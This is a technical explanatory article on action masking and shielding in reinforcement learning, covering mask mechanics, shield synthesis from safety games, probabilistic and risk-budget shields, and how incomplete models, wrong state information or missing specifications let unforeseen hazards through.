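# Action masking and shielding against unsafe actions, and the limits of incomplete masks

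## What an action mask does

Action masking and shielding are methods for keeping an AI agent from taking actions its designers want to rule out. An action mask removes forbidden options before the agent chooses. A shield uses a safety rule and a model of the environment to work out which actions could lead to harm, then either withholds those actions or overrides the agent's choice. Both methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, and developers now put similar rules on language-model agents that send emails, edit files or run code. Neither method blocks an action that is dangerous for a reason nobody wrote into the rule or the model.

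### Agents, policies and masks

In reinforcement learning, the program that makes the choices is called the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward, that scores the result. The agent's policy is its way of choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a run, called the return. Researchers model this as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

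An action mask is a function m(s, a) that equals 1 if the agent may choose action a in state s, and 0 if it may not. Suppose a warehouse robot can drive forward, reverse, turn left, turn right, raise its fork or lower it. When the fork is already on the floor, lowering it makes no sense, so a mathematical description could give that state only five actions. But a neural network that represents a policy has a fixed number of outputs, as Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*. "Lower the fork" therefore keeps its output in every state, and the mask assigns it 0 when the fork is on the floor. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) adds a hardware reason for the popularity of masks. Graphics processors are fast when they run one operation over a whole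 table of states and actions, and multiplying by a table of ones and zeros doesn't change the table's shape.

### Invalid actions and unsafe actions

If a forklift robot tries to lower a fork that is already down, the action is invalid, so the environment ignores it and the robot wastes a step. Driving forward off the edge of a loading dock is an unsafe action because it takes effect and causes harm.

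Most work on masking concerns invalid actions, which are easy to confuse with unsafe ones. Gymnasium's *Action Masking in the Taxi Environment*, a tutorial from a widely used library of training environments, recommends masks to stop actions that "could be dangerous or impossible". But according to Gymnasium's description of the game, the taxi mask records only whether an action will change the state. It therefore blocks "north" when there is a wall to the north. If the game had pedestrians, the mask would permit the taxi to run one over, because that would change the state.

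Other masks combine both purposes. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as valid only if it is both applicable and safe. Its mask for Craftax, a survival game, blocks crafting without materials, which does nothing, and also blocks steps into lava. This is sensible for training, but it hides a difference in how serious mistakes are. A wrong entry about crafting wastes a step, while touching lava ends the episode in the smaller version of the game. It also hides a difference in where the knowledge comes from. Zabounidis and colleagues copied the preconditions in their mask from the game's code, but outside a game there is no code to copy. The mobile robot in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) has a mask that forbids forward and turning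 moves when the robot senses an obstacle, so the mask covers only what the sensors detect.

### Missed hazards and needless blocks

Let U(s) be the set of actions that are truly unsafe in state s, and B(s) the set that the mask blocks there. The mask can then go wrong in two ways:

- A missed hazard is an action in U(s) but not in B(s), so it is unsafe and the mask allows it.
- A needless block is an action in B(s) but not in U(s), so it is safe and the mask forbids it.

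Suppose the warehouse robot faces the edge of the dock and a worker has just walked up behind it. U(s) contains "forward" and "reverse". The mask, which an engineer wrote from the floor plan, blocks "forward" because of the edge but allows "reverse", which is a missed hazard. It also blocks "turn left" because of a shelf that was removed last week, which is a needless block. Nobody can find either error by inspecting the mask alone, because U(s) depends on what is actually in the warehouse, and the engineer had only the floor plan.

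Blocking actions needlessly can limit what an agent achieves. Stappert and colleagues trained agents on three industrial planning problems, using masks to keep them close to the actions that human expertise suggested. Some of these masks improved results considerably, and in one problem the agent never learned the task without a mask. But overly restrictive masks kept agents from finding better solutions.

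If an action must pass two masks, it is blocked whenever either mask blocks it. Compared with using one of the masks alone, this misses no more hazards but blocks at least as many safe actions. Stappert and colleagues also define a combination by priority, in which the first mask applies alone in any state where it blocks something, and the second applies only in the remaining states. This can let unsafe actions through if the first mask is a scheduling preference and the second is a safety rule, because the safety rule doesn't apply in any state where the preference blocks an action.

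### Deny-lists and allow-lists

The simplest masks are lists. A deny-list blocks the actions on it and permits all others, while an allow-list permits only the actions on it. Computer security has long used both. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *whitelist*, another name for an allow-list, as a list of things "known to be benign" and approved for use. NIST describes the policy behind it as "default deny all or allow by exception".

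An allow-list has a safer default than a deny-list because it blocks actions that nobody thought about. Suppose the robot gets a new attachment that adds the action "tilt the fork". A deny-list lets the action through, which is a missed hazard if the action is dangerous. An allow-list blocks it until someone approves it, so the worst outcome is a needless block.

An action mask does not help when an allowed action has an effect that nobody foresaw. "Reverse" belongs on any reasonable allow-list for a forklift, but it remains allowed when a worker is standing behind the machine. Whoever approved it had certain situations in mind, but the danger depends on both the action and the state. Designers can attach conditions, such as "reverse only if the rear sensor reads clear", but these cover only the dangers they thought of, and the mask then relies on the sensor as well. Checking the conditions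 may also take a lot of computation. Reboul and colleagues give the example of civil engineering, where each action refines a building design and checking whether the result meets the project's constraints may take extensive simulation.

### What the mask does to the probabilities

Game-playing systems for StarCraft II and Dota 2 used action masks before anyone had explained in detail why they work. The Dota 2 system had 1,837,080 possible actions, most of them invalid at any given moment. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) later explained why masks work, using an example small enough to work through by hand.

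There is one decision, with four actions a₀ to a₃, and every action earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The policy network gives each action a raw score, called a logit. To get probabilities, the softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Four logits of 1.0 give four probabilities of 0.25. Now suppose a₂ is invalid. The mask replaces its logit with a huge negative number, −10⁸, and since e to that power is zero for all practical purposes, the probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. (The same operation works on a language model, which has a logit for every possible next word fragment.)

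The mask also changes what the agent learns. After an episode, a policy-gradient algorithm shifts the logits in the direction that makes a well-rewarded choice more likely. For the chosen action the gradient is 1 minus its probability, and for every other action it is minus that action's probability, all multiplied by the return, which here is 1. If the agent chose a₀, the numbers are these:

| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
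|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient without mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient with mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The policy gradient theorem still applies when a mask changes the logits. The theorem, which guarantees that such updates point towards higher return, requires the action probabilities to be differentiable with respect to the network's parameters. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The network and mask together are therefore a policy, and the masked update is that policy's true gradient.

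The proof covers the network only when its mask is on. The zero under a₂ is a reason for concern about the network without the mask. No gradient reaches a masked logit, so training never teaches the agent that the action is bad. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) notes that training therefore punishes a permitted action with a disappointing result more than it punishes a forbidden one.

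### Masking against penalties

The older way to deal with invalid actions is to let the agent try them and subtract a penalty from the reward. Huang and Ontañón compared this penalty with masking in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. A worker earned 1 point for harvesting a resource and another for carrying it to base, in games of at most 200 steps. The agents trained for 500,000 steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm, using four random seeds per setting. Bigger maps are harder because every action must specify the square of the unit to command, and usually only two squares hold a usable unit. A random guess then has a 2 in 16 chance of being right on the 4×4 map and a 2 in 576 chance on the 24×24 map.

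These are the average returns over the last ten episodes:

| Map | Masking | Penalty 0 | Penalty −0.01 | Penalty −0.1 | Penalty −1 | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.00 | 30.25 | 40.00 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 33.53 |
| 10×10 | 40.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 25.93 |
| 16×16 | 40.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 17.32 |
| 24×24 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 17.37 |

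From 10×10 upward, none of the penalties produced a return above 1. The largest penalty did worst, apparently because it discouraged all exploration. *VAM* (2026), a paper on masking in chess, observes that as the penalty grows without limit, the optimal policy gives forbidden actions zero probability, as a mask would. However, the agent still has to explore to find that policy.

Zabounidis and colleagues later identified a mechanism that makes this hard. In Craftax, the action "descend" works only on a staircase. An agent without a mask tries it elsewhere, gets nothing, and lowers its probability. Because the network shares parameters across states, the probability also drops at staircases the agent has not reached yet, from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. After a billion steps, though, their best unmasked agent had nearly caught up, with a return of 43.9 against 45.6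 with the mask. So the large gap in the μRTS table is probably due partly to the short training run.

Huang and Ontañón also tried a version of masking that samples actions from the masked probabilities but updates the policy with the unmasked gradient. It scored well (59.61 on the smallest map), but the policy changed far more abruptly between updates. On the largest map, it needed 49% of the training run to solve the task, compared with 18% for proper masking.

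### An incomplete mask, and no mask

The mask in the μRTS experiment was incomplete, which matters more for safety than the headline result. For simplicity, Huang and Ontañón masked only the choice of unit and the choice of attack target, so an agent could still pick an impossible direction for a move. In a harvesting game this wastes a step. None of their error counts covers such choices, and the agents still scored 40, so a high return is no evidence that a mask is complete.

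When Huang and Ontañón switched the mask off after training, returns fell to between 33.5 and 17.3, and the agents made invalid choices again. On the 16×16 map, they picked an invalid unit about 165 times per game, out of at most 200 steps. Huang and Ontañón were optimistic, noting that the agents still behaved usefully and did far better than the penalty-trained ones on the larger maps. That is a fair point about performance, but if the forbidden actions had been dangerous, the 165 invalid choices would matter more.

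The Craftax work supports the more pessimistic reading. Agents that trained only with a mask gave "descend" a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was invalid, over ten times what random choice would give, and only the mask stopped them from choosing it. Zabounidis and colleagues also report that return fell from 45.6 to −0.9 without the true mask, but this drop is weaker evidence than its size suggests because they ran that agent on predicted masks although it had no trained predictor. The figure therefore reflects bad masks as much as missing ones. With a predictor trained alongside the policy, the return without the true mask was 43.2. However, the predictor learns from the hand-written mask, so nothing trains it to recognize hazards that the mask omits.

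### Masks in current software

Masking is now a routine feature of reinforcement-learning libraries. SB3-Contrib's *Maskable PPO*, an extension of the Stable-Baselines3 library, implements Huang and Ontañón's method. The user writes the function that returns the mask, and a comment in the sample code reads "Do whatever you'd like in this function", so the user is responsible for making the mask complete. The software applies the mask automatically during training. After training, its use is "manual and optional", in SB3-Contrib's words, and the developer must fetch the current mask and pass it in at every step. If the developer omits that argument, the agent runs without a mask, as in the last column of the table.

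In PettingZoo's *Tutorial* on games with several agents, each agent's observation includes its own mask. ROS's *CXRLMaskablePPONode* packages maskable PPO for teams of robots. A shield can also generate the mask, so it need not be handwritten. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) pass a shield's output to the same maskable PPO as a list of true and false values.

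## How a shield decides which actions are safe

A handwritten mask works when an engineer can tell from the current state that an action is bad. But many accidents become unavoidable several steps before they happen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which introduced shields to reinforcement learning, gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. A mask that blocks "drive forward" at the edge is useless because a fast car goes over anyway, so the car has to slow down long before it gets there.

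Suppose a car at speed 4 covers four cells of road per step, and that before each move the agent can raise the speed by one, keep it or lower it by one. If the agent brakes as hard as it can from speed 4, the car rolls three cells, then two, then one, and stops after six. With five cells left before the edge, the car can't stop in time, although it can stay on the road for two more steps. With six cells left, braking is the only safe action, and keeping the same speed, which is harmless on an open road, would send the car over the edge. A shield computes which actions are safe in every state of a model.

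### From a safety rule to a game

The computation needs a safety specification and an environment model. The specification states what must never happen. Any violation must show up after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. Examples are "the tank never runs dry" and "a valve, once opened, stays open for at least three seconds". Alshiekh and colleagues write these rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". An algorithm translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads events one at a time and enters an error state when the rule is broken. For the valve rule, the automaton's state records how long ago the valve last switched.

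The environment model is a second automaton, which describes what can follow each action. It can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety, but it must be conservative, meaning that it allows everything the real environment can do. It must also include the quantities that safety depends on. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) point out in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* that a car one metre from a wall is safe if parked but unsafe at high speed. A model that holds only the current position is therefore not enough. They prove that a shield using only positions must store one past position to enforce a speed limit and two to enforce an acceleration limit.

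Pairing the states of the two automata produces a game. One player picks the agent's actions, and an opponent picks the environment's responses from those the model allows. The agent wins if the game never reaches the error state. Because the opponent may pick any allowed response, even an improbable one, a winning strategy avoids the error state whether the environment behaves randomly or adversarially.

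The solution runs backwards from the accident. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in *Communications of the ACM*, describe the procedure:

1. Put all unsafe states into a set of dangerous states.
2. Add every state in which each available action leaves the opponent some response that leads into the set.
3. Repeat the second step until the set stops growing.

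In the car example, the first pass adds "speed 2, no cells left", since the car rolls one cell too far even with the hardest braking. The second pass adds "speed 3, two cells left", and the third adds "speed 4, five cells left". The states that never enter the set form the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield allows an action only if every possible response keeps the play inside that region. Each state in the region has at least one such action, so the agent never gets stuck. The running time grows only linearly with the size of the game, but the game can be enormous.

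### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrate the method on a 100-litre hot-water tank. The inlet valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second when open, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out at all times. The level must stay between 1 and 99 litres. To limit wear, the controller must keep each valve setting, open or closed, for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy, and it has to discover how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

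If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, the level is at most 98 after two seconds, which is still safe. But the valve must stay open for a third second, and the level could then reach 94 + 3 × 2 = 100. From 93 litres the worst case is 93 + 3 × 2 = 99, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. Similarly, closing the valve commits the tank to three seconds without inflow, during which up to 3 litres can leave, so the valve must stay open until the level reaches 4.

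The numbers 93 and 4 come from solving the game, which has 602 states, and do not appear in the specification. Opening the valve at 94 would usually do no harm, since an overflow requires maximum inflow and no outflow for three seconds in a row. The shield blocks it because the model allows that sequence. If the real pipe never delivers more than 1.5 litres per second, the block is unnecessary, but only a more accurate model would remove it.

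### What the guarantee says

The shield guarantees that no violation occurs if the real environment behaves as the model allows. This holds for any policy, even that of an agent that has learned nothing yet, because the run starts in the winning region, every allowed action keeps it there, and the error state is outside it.

The game also needs a rule for observations that contradict the model, such as a tank that gains 5 litres in one second. Alshiekh and colleagues count these cases as wins for the agent, because they require the shield to work only in environments that fit the model. The game then enters what they call a "paradise state", from which the agent always wins. Every action counts as safe there, so a shield built exactly this way stops blocking anything once an observation contradicts the model.

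They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice could reliably prevent. A needless block therefore happens only when the model allows behavior that the real environment can't produce.

### Before or after the agent's choice

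Pre-shielding gives the agent only the safe actions to choose from, so it amounts to an action mask computed from the game. The learning algorithm has to accept a mask, as maskable PPO does. With post-shielding, the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces the choice if it is unsafe. This works with any algorithm, and even with a finished policy that nobody can retrain. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one.

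Post-shielding complicates learning because the agent may choose one action and receive the reward for another. Suppose it picks "accelerate" near the cliff and the shield brakes instead. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways of handling the reward:

- The agent receives a punishment for "accelerate". This discourages the choice, but nothing guarantees that the final policy avoids it.
- The agent credits "accelerate" with the reward that braking earned. If braking went well, the agent learns to prefer accelerating, since in its experience accelerating near a cliff is followed by a good outcome.

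Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. Experiments support this, as they did for agents whose mask Huang and Ontañón removed. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents played a competitive version of the game Snake. When all of them ran without a shield after 270,000 training episodes, the agent that had trained without one outperformed every agent that had trained with one. A penalty of 100 points for each blocked action did not fix this, possibly because it punished moves that could lead to a crash later and not the moves that immediately caused one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes agents as "overly reliant" on a shield that suddenly disappears, and proposes applying the shield with a falling probability instead. The agent then learns from its own unsafe actions, which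 is acceptable in a simulator but defeats the shield's purpose on a real machine.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues, who published the work at the AAAI conference in 2018, tested shields in four settings.

In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. One grid also had bombs, on which the robot could stay for at most two consecutive steps, and the other had a moving opponent. Computing each shield took two seconds or less. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the grid with the opponent, the only version that found the best path submitted three ranked actions at a time and received no penalty for corrections.

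In the second setting, a simulated car drove around a block, moving 3 pixels per step and turning by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield forced a submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing too early without rescued divers. The score was about the same with and without the shield, but the shielded agent broke neither rule. In the water tank, both shielded and unshielded agents found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

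These results show that a correct shield works and need not slow learning down, but no experiment tested a shield with a faulty model. Alshiekh and colleagues describe the grid-world models as "precise". In Seaquest, the agent had to play from screen images, but the shield read depth, oxygen and divers directly from the simulator's state.

### Shields that accept some risk

An absolute shield blocks every action that could lead to an unavoidable accident, however unlikely. If a gust of wind can push a drone into a building from anywhere on its route, no action is safe and the winning region is empty. Probabilistic shields put the probabilities back into the model and allow actions that carry a small risk.

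*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes a shield that allows an action if its risk, multiplied by a number δ between 0 and 1, is no greater than the risk of the safest action available in that state. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. In a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, too few to keep Pac-Man from being encircled. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's success rate from 16% to 71%.

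In the 2025 review, an action is safe if, after taking it, the agent could still keep the probability of an accident within the next h steps at or below a fixed threshold ε. Let r(s, h) be the smallest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps. It equals 1 if s is unsafe. Otherwise, the risk of action a is the average of r(s′, h − 1) over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities, and r(s, h) is the lowest risk among the actions. The limit on h matters because even a tiny risk per step makes an accident nearly certain if the run goes on forever.

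Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues show the effect of the threshold with a delivery drone flying among buildings. Each cell of the map has a wind direction, and with 5% probability the wind pushes the drone that way. The shields looked 20 steps ahead, with the threshold ε set to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With ε at 0, it went all the way around them. Lower thresholds meant fewer crashes in training, but the drone learned faster and got higher rewards with ε at 0.03 or 0.05 than with ε at 0 or no shield.

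If no action meets the threshold, the shield needs a fallback, such as landing the drone or allowing only the least risky action.

### Step risk and total risk

A threshold on each action does not limit the risk of the whole run. The review gives an example in which the probability of an accident within four steps must not exceed 0.1. Any policy that takes a risky action B at most once satisfies this limit. The shield applies the same test at every step and allows B each time, because B is acceptable as long as the agent plays safe afterwards. An agent that takes B every time therefore breaks the limit, although each action passed the test. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues accept this as a "clear downside". Banning B altogether would leave some environments with no permitted action, and they consider shields that keep track of past risks conservative and hard to compute.

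*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives an example in which an agent passes through three stages and the risk of an accident over the whole run must not exceed 20%. In each of the first two stages, the agent can take a safe action or a shortcut with a 10% chance of an accident. The third stage carries an unavoidable 10% risk. At the first stage, taking the shortcut and then playing safe gives a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is under the limit. At the second stage, the risk of taking the shortcut, counted from there onwards, is also 0.19. But an agent that takes both shortcuts has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is over the limit.

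Jansen and colleagues warned of this weakness from the start, writing in 2018 that a series of bad choices could still violate the specification with high probability. Some newer shields still have it because this keeps the computation manageable. For example, the shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ignores risk taken before the current state.

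One solution is to limit the accident probability for the whole run. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) attach a "safety level" to each state, which is the largest accident probability still permitted from there. The average level of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, must not exceed the current level. In the three-stage example, the agent starts with 0.2. If it takes the first shortcut, the possible accident uses up 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 has to cover the 90% of cases in which the agent survives. That leaves a level of about 0.11 at the second stage. The second shortcut needs 0.19, so the agent can no longer simply choose it. If it had avoided the first shortcut, it would still have 0.2 and could take the second. The limit holds for the whole run, provided that the probabilities in the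 model are right.

Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit on the probability of an accident strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose the limit is 50% and a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a button that causes an accident. A policy of pressing the button only in the first room is safe, and so is a policy of pressing it only in the second, but a policy of pressing it in both makes an accident certain. When the agent reaches for the button in the first room, the shield has no record of what it would have done in the second. If the shield allows both presses, an agent that would press the button in either room exceeds the limit. If it blocks either press, it interferes with a safe policy. An absolute shield, which has a limit of zero, can block both presses without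 this conflict because no safe policy includes either one.

The best attainable shield therefore enforces the limit and could not allow any further policy without breaking it. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated. They approach it step by step, starting from a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then add choices from the agent's records, each with the history that led to it, and keep an addition only if the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. They can do this in advance from logs (offline) or between episodes (online). Updating the shield during an episode would make it unsafe, even if every version is safe on its own.

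For a drone-delivery task with a reward-seeking agent and a limit of 0.2, they report these results:

| Shield | Accident probability | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% |
| Only the safest actions | 0.000 | 20.7% |
| Threshold on each step | 0.240 | 100% |
| Built online | 0.160 | 53.8% |
| Built offline | 0.200 | 65.6% |
| Built offline, ignoring history | 0.054 | 23.9% |

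The step-by-step threshold blocked nothing here and exceeded the limit. The offline shield used the whole allowance and permitted three times as many actions as the strictest shield. In a few other tests, however, the step-by-step threshold allowed more actions and happened to stay within the limit. The new shields also need a lot of data, often about 40,000 construction steps, before they allow nearly as many actions as they ever will. Like the risk budget, they assume the model is fully known.

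### Where the model comes from

Writing the model is often the hardest part of building a shield. Pranger and Könighofer automate this step for a family of grid worlds called MiniGridSafe. Their software generates the model from the simulator's definition of the environment. A second tool, TempestPy, then computes the risk of each action and outputs a Boolean mask. In one test, an agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept accidents rare, while an unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

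The tool currently handles only small state spaces, because it lists every state explicitly. In MiniGridSafe, the model matches the environment by construction, so these tests again don't show how a shield performs with a faulty model. For any other environment, the user has to supply the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. Some methods learn the probabilities from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this, and its guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

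## How unforeseen hazards pass through a shield

A shield's guarantee assumes that its model is correct, it receives the correct state, and its specification covers every harm that matters. An unforeseen hazard gets through when one of these assumptions fails. Researchers have proposed fixes for each case, but each fix relies on further assumptions.

### When the environment breaks the model

The shield for the hot-water tank lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres, because its model caps the inflow at 2 litres per second. Suppose higher water pressure raises the inflow to 3 litres per second. The valve has to stay open for three seconds, so with no outflow the level can reach 93 + 3 × 3 = 102 litres in a 100-litre tank. A shield computed with the correct inflow would forbid opening the valve above 90 litres, so the old shield misses a hazard between 90 and 93 litres.

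This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies only to tanks that fit the model. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a run can break the specification only after the environment does something the model excludes. Here that happens in the first second, when the level rises from 93 to 96.

At that point the game enters the "paradise state", because Alshiekh and colleagues count a game state as safe if the specification is not in its error state or if the model is in its error state. Without the second condition, the opponent could win at any time by making an impossible move, such as filling the tank in one second, so no state would be winning and no shield could exist. But once the game enters the paradise state, it never leaves.

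A shield built exactly this way would therefore stop blocking after the first second, and the agent could leave the valve open until the tank overflowed. The agent could also open the valve at 98 litres a week later, when the pressure was back to normal. This follows from the construction, not from an experiment.

A shield that reads only the level cannot detect some departures from the model. If 3 litres per second flow in while 1 litre per second flows out, the level rises by 2 litres per second, which the model allows. The shield cannot detect the excess inflow until the outflow stops.

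### Fallbacks and repairs

The simplest remedy is a fallback action, such as braking, which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends for any state outside the winning region. In the tank, closing the valve at 96 litres prevents the overflow but breaks the rule that the valve must stay open for three seconds, so an engineer has to decide in advance which rule takes priority. The fallback can also come too late. With an inflow of 8 litres per second, the tank would overflow within the first second, before any observation had shown that the model was wrong.

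Another option is to correct the specification while the system is running. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use a type of specification that lists assumptions about the environment separately from the guarantees that the controller must keep. One of their examples is a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, and it must stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the repair goes as follows:

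1. A checker notices that the assumption has failed and pauses the agent.
2. A learning program weakens the assumption until it fits what happened.
3. A second program tests whether any controller could still keep all the guarantees. None can, because the pump would have to be on and off at once.
4. The learning program weakens a guarantee, so that high water requires pumping only when there is no methane.
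5. The second program computes a new shield.

Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a mine where the assumption held and tested them in one where it could fail. A fixed shield that enforced both guarantees succeeded throughout training but failed every time in the test. The repaired shield succeeded in both, with a slightly lower test reward (−765 against −747). In Seaquest, they made the submarine's oxygen run down twice as fast once it fell to a certain level. Shields based on the old rate failed almost every time, while the repaired one always kept the submarine from running out of oxygen.

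In these scores, "success" means keeping the repaired guarantees, so the water in the mine can stay high for as long as the methane lasts without counting as a failure. Georgescu and colleagues also had to assume that the methane always clears for two steps at some point, since otherwise the pump might never run.

The repair also starts only after an assumption has failed, and conditions in the mine keep changing while the agent is paused. The repair requires a finite-state description of the environment, and the search for a new specification can be slow when the old one is large. Most importantly for unforeseen hazards, the checker can detect only what it has variables for. In the mine these are high water, methane and the pump. If carbon monoxide builds up, every assumption still holds and the repair never starts.

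Other adaptive shields start cautious and relax as measurements come in. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an expert writes a model that contains unknown quantities. For example, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the acceleration the controller requests, and θ and φ are unknown. The shield relies only on the braking power that the measurements so far can guarantee. A train at speed v that brakes at rate b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. At 30 metres per second, that is 900 metres if the guaranteed braking rate is 0.5 m/s², and 450 metres once measurements have raised it to 1 m/s².

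This removes needless blocks but doesn't reveal hazards outside the formula. If the train runs onto icy rails and θ changes during the journey, the environment no longer meets the stated assumptions, so Feng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply.

### Events that never appeared in the data

Shields that allow some risk need probabilities, which are often estimated from data. If an action led to an accident in 3 of 100 trials, the true probability could easily be higher than 3%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each estimate with a range of possible probabilities, and the shield must meet its safety threshold even for the worst values in those ranges.

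The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, Pac-Man and a grid world with bombs, with up to 20,000 samples for each pair of state and action. With few or moderate numbers of samples, shields based on point estimates often missed the safety threshold, although their agents often earned high rewards. The robust shields met the threshold but were more cautious, and with too few samples the ranges were so wide that no shield could meet it. Each safety score came from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three random seeds, so the experiments could not have detected rare failures.

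The paper also notes that sampling alone can never prove a transition impossible. Suppose an action has been tried n times without ever causing a certain accident. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is the probability p for which such a lucky run would have only a 2.5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For n = 20,000, this gives about 0.00018, or one accident in roughly 5,400 attempts. The data would then not rule out a total risk of about 17% for an agent that takes the action 1,000 times. The real intervals are wider, because the 95% confidence has to hold for all transitions at once.

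A common workaround is to assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. Suppose the minimum is 0.01 and the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed outcomes add up to 0.995. At most 0.005 then remains for anything else, so an unseen transition can't exist, up to the chosen confidence. But the assumption also rules out an accident with a probability of 0.001, whatever the data. This is a serious limitation for a safety mechanism, since many disasters are rare. The experiments assumed either a known minimum or a complete list of the possible transitions. The samples also came from a simulator, so they could not have included a hazard missing from it.

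### When the shield has the wrong state

A shield can have a perfect model of how the world changes but wrong information about its current state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision", but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. The marks can also be wrong. If a drone's map shows a cell as free although a crane went up there yesterday, the shield will let the drone fly into the crane.

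When an agent can't observe its state directly, the shield can track every state the agent might be in and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* proves that a conservative model, one that includes every transition that can happen, is also enough for a guarantee here, even if its probabilities are wrong. If the model leaves out any of these transitions, a hard guarantee is generally impossible. In experiments with correct models, shielded agents never broke the safety rule, while unshielded ones broke it in an average of 3,153 out of 5,000 training episodes.

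One of the test environments is a grid with traps, where the agent sees only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or on an ordinary cell. A move takes it one cell, or two if it slips. If the modeller sets the chance of slipping at 10% when it is really 30%, the shield's list of cells the agent could be in stays the same, and so does the shield. But if the modeller forgets about slipping, the list can omit the agent's actual cell, and the shield then checks whether a move would be safe from cells the agent isn't in.

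*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) gives the same warning about models whose transitions don't match reality. Its method divides a large environment into parts and computes a shield for each, which makes shields possible for environments about a hundred times larger. Dividing the environment also adds a way to miss a hazard, because the guarantee fails if some state belongs to none of the parts.

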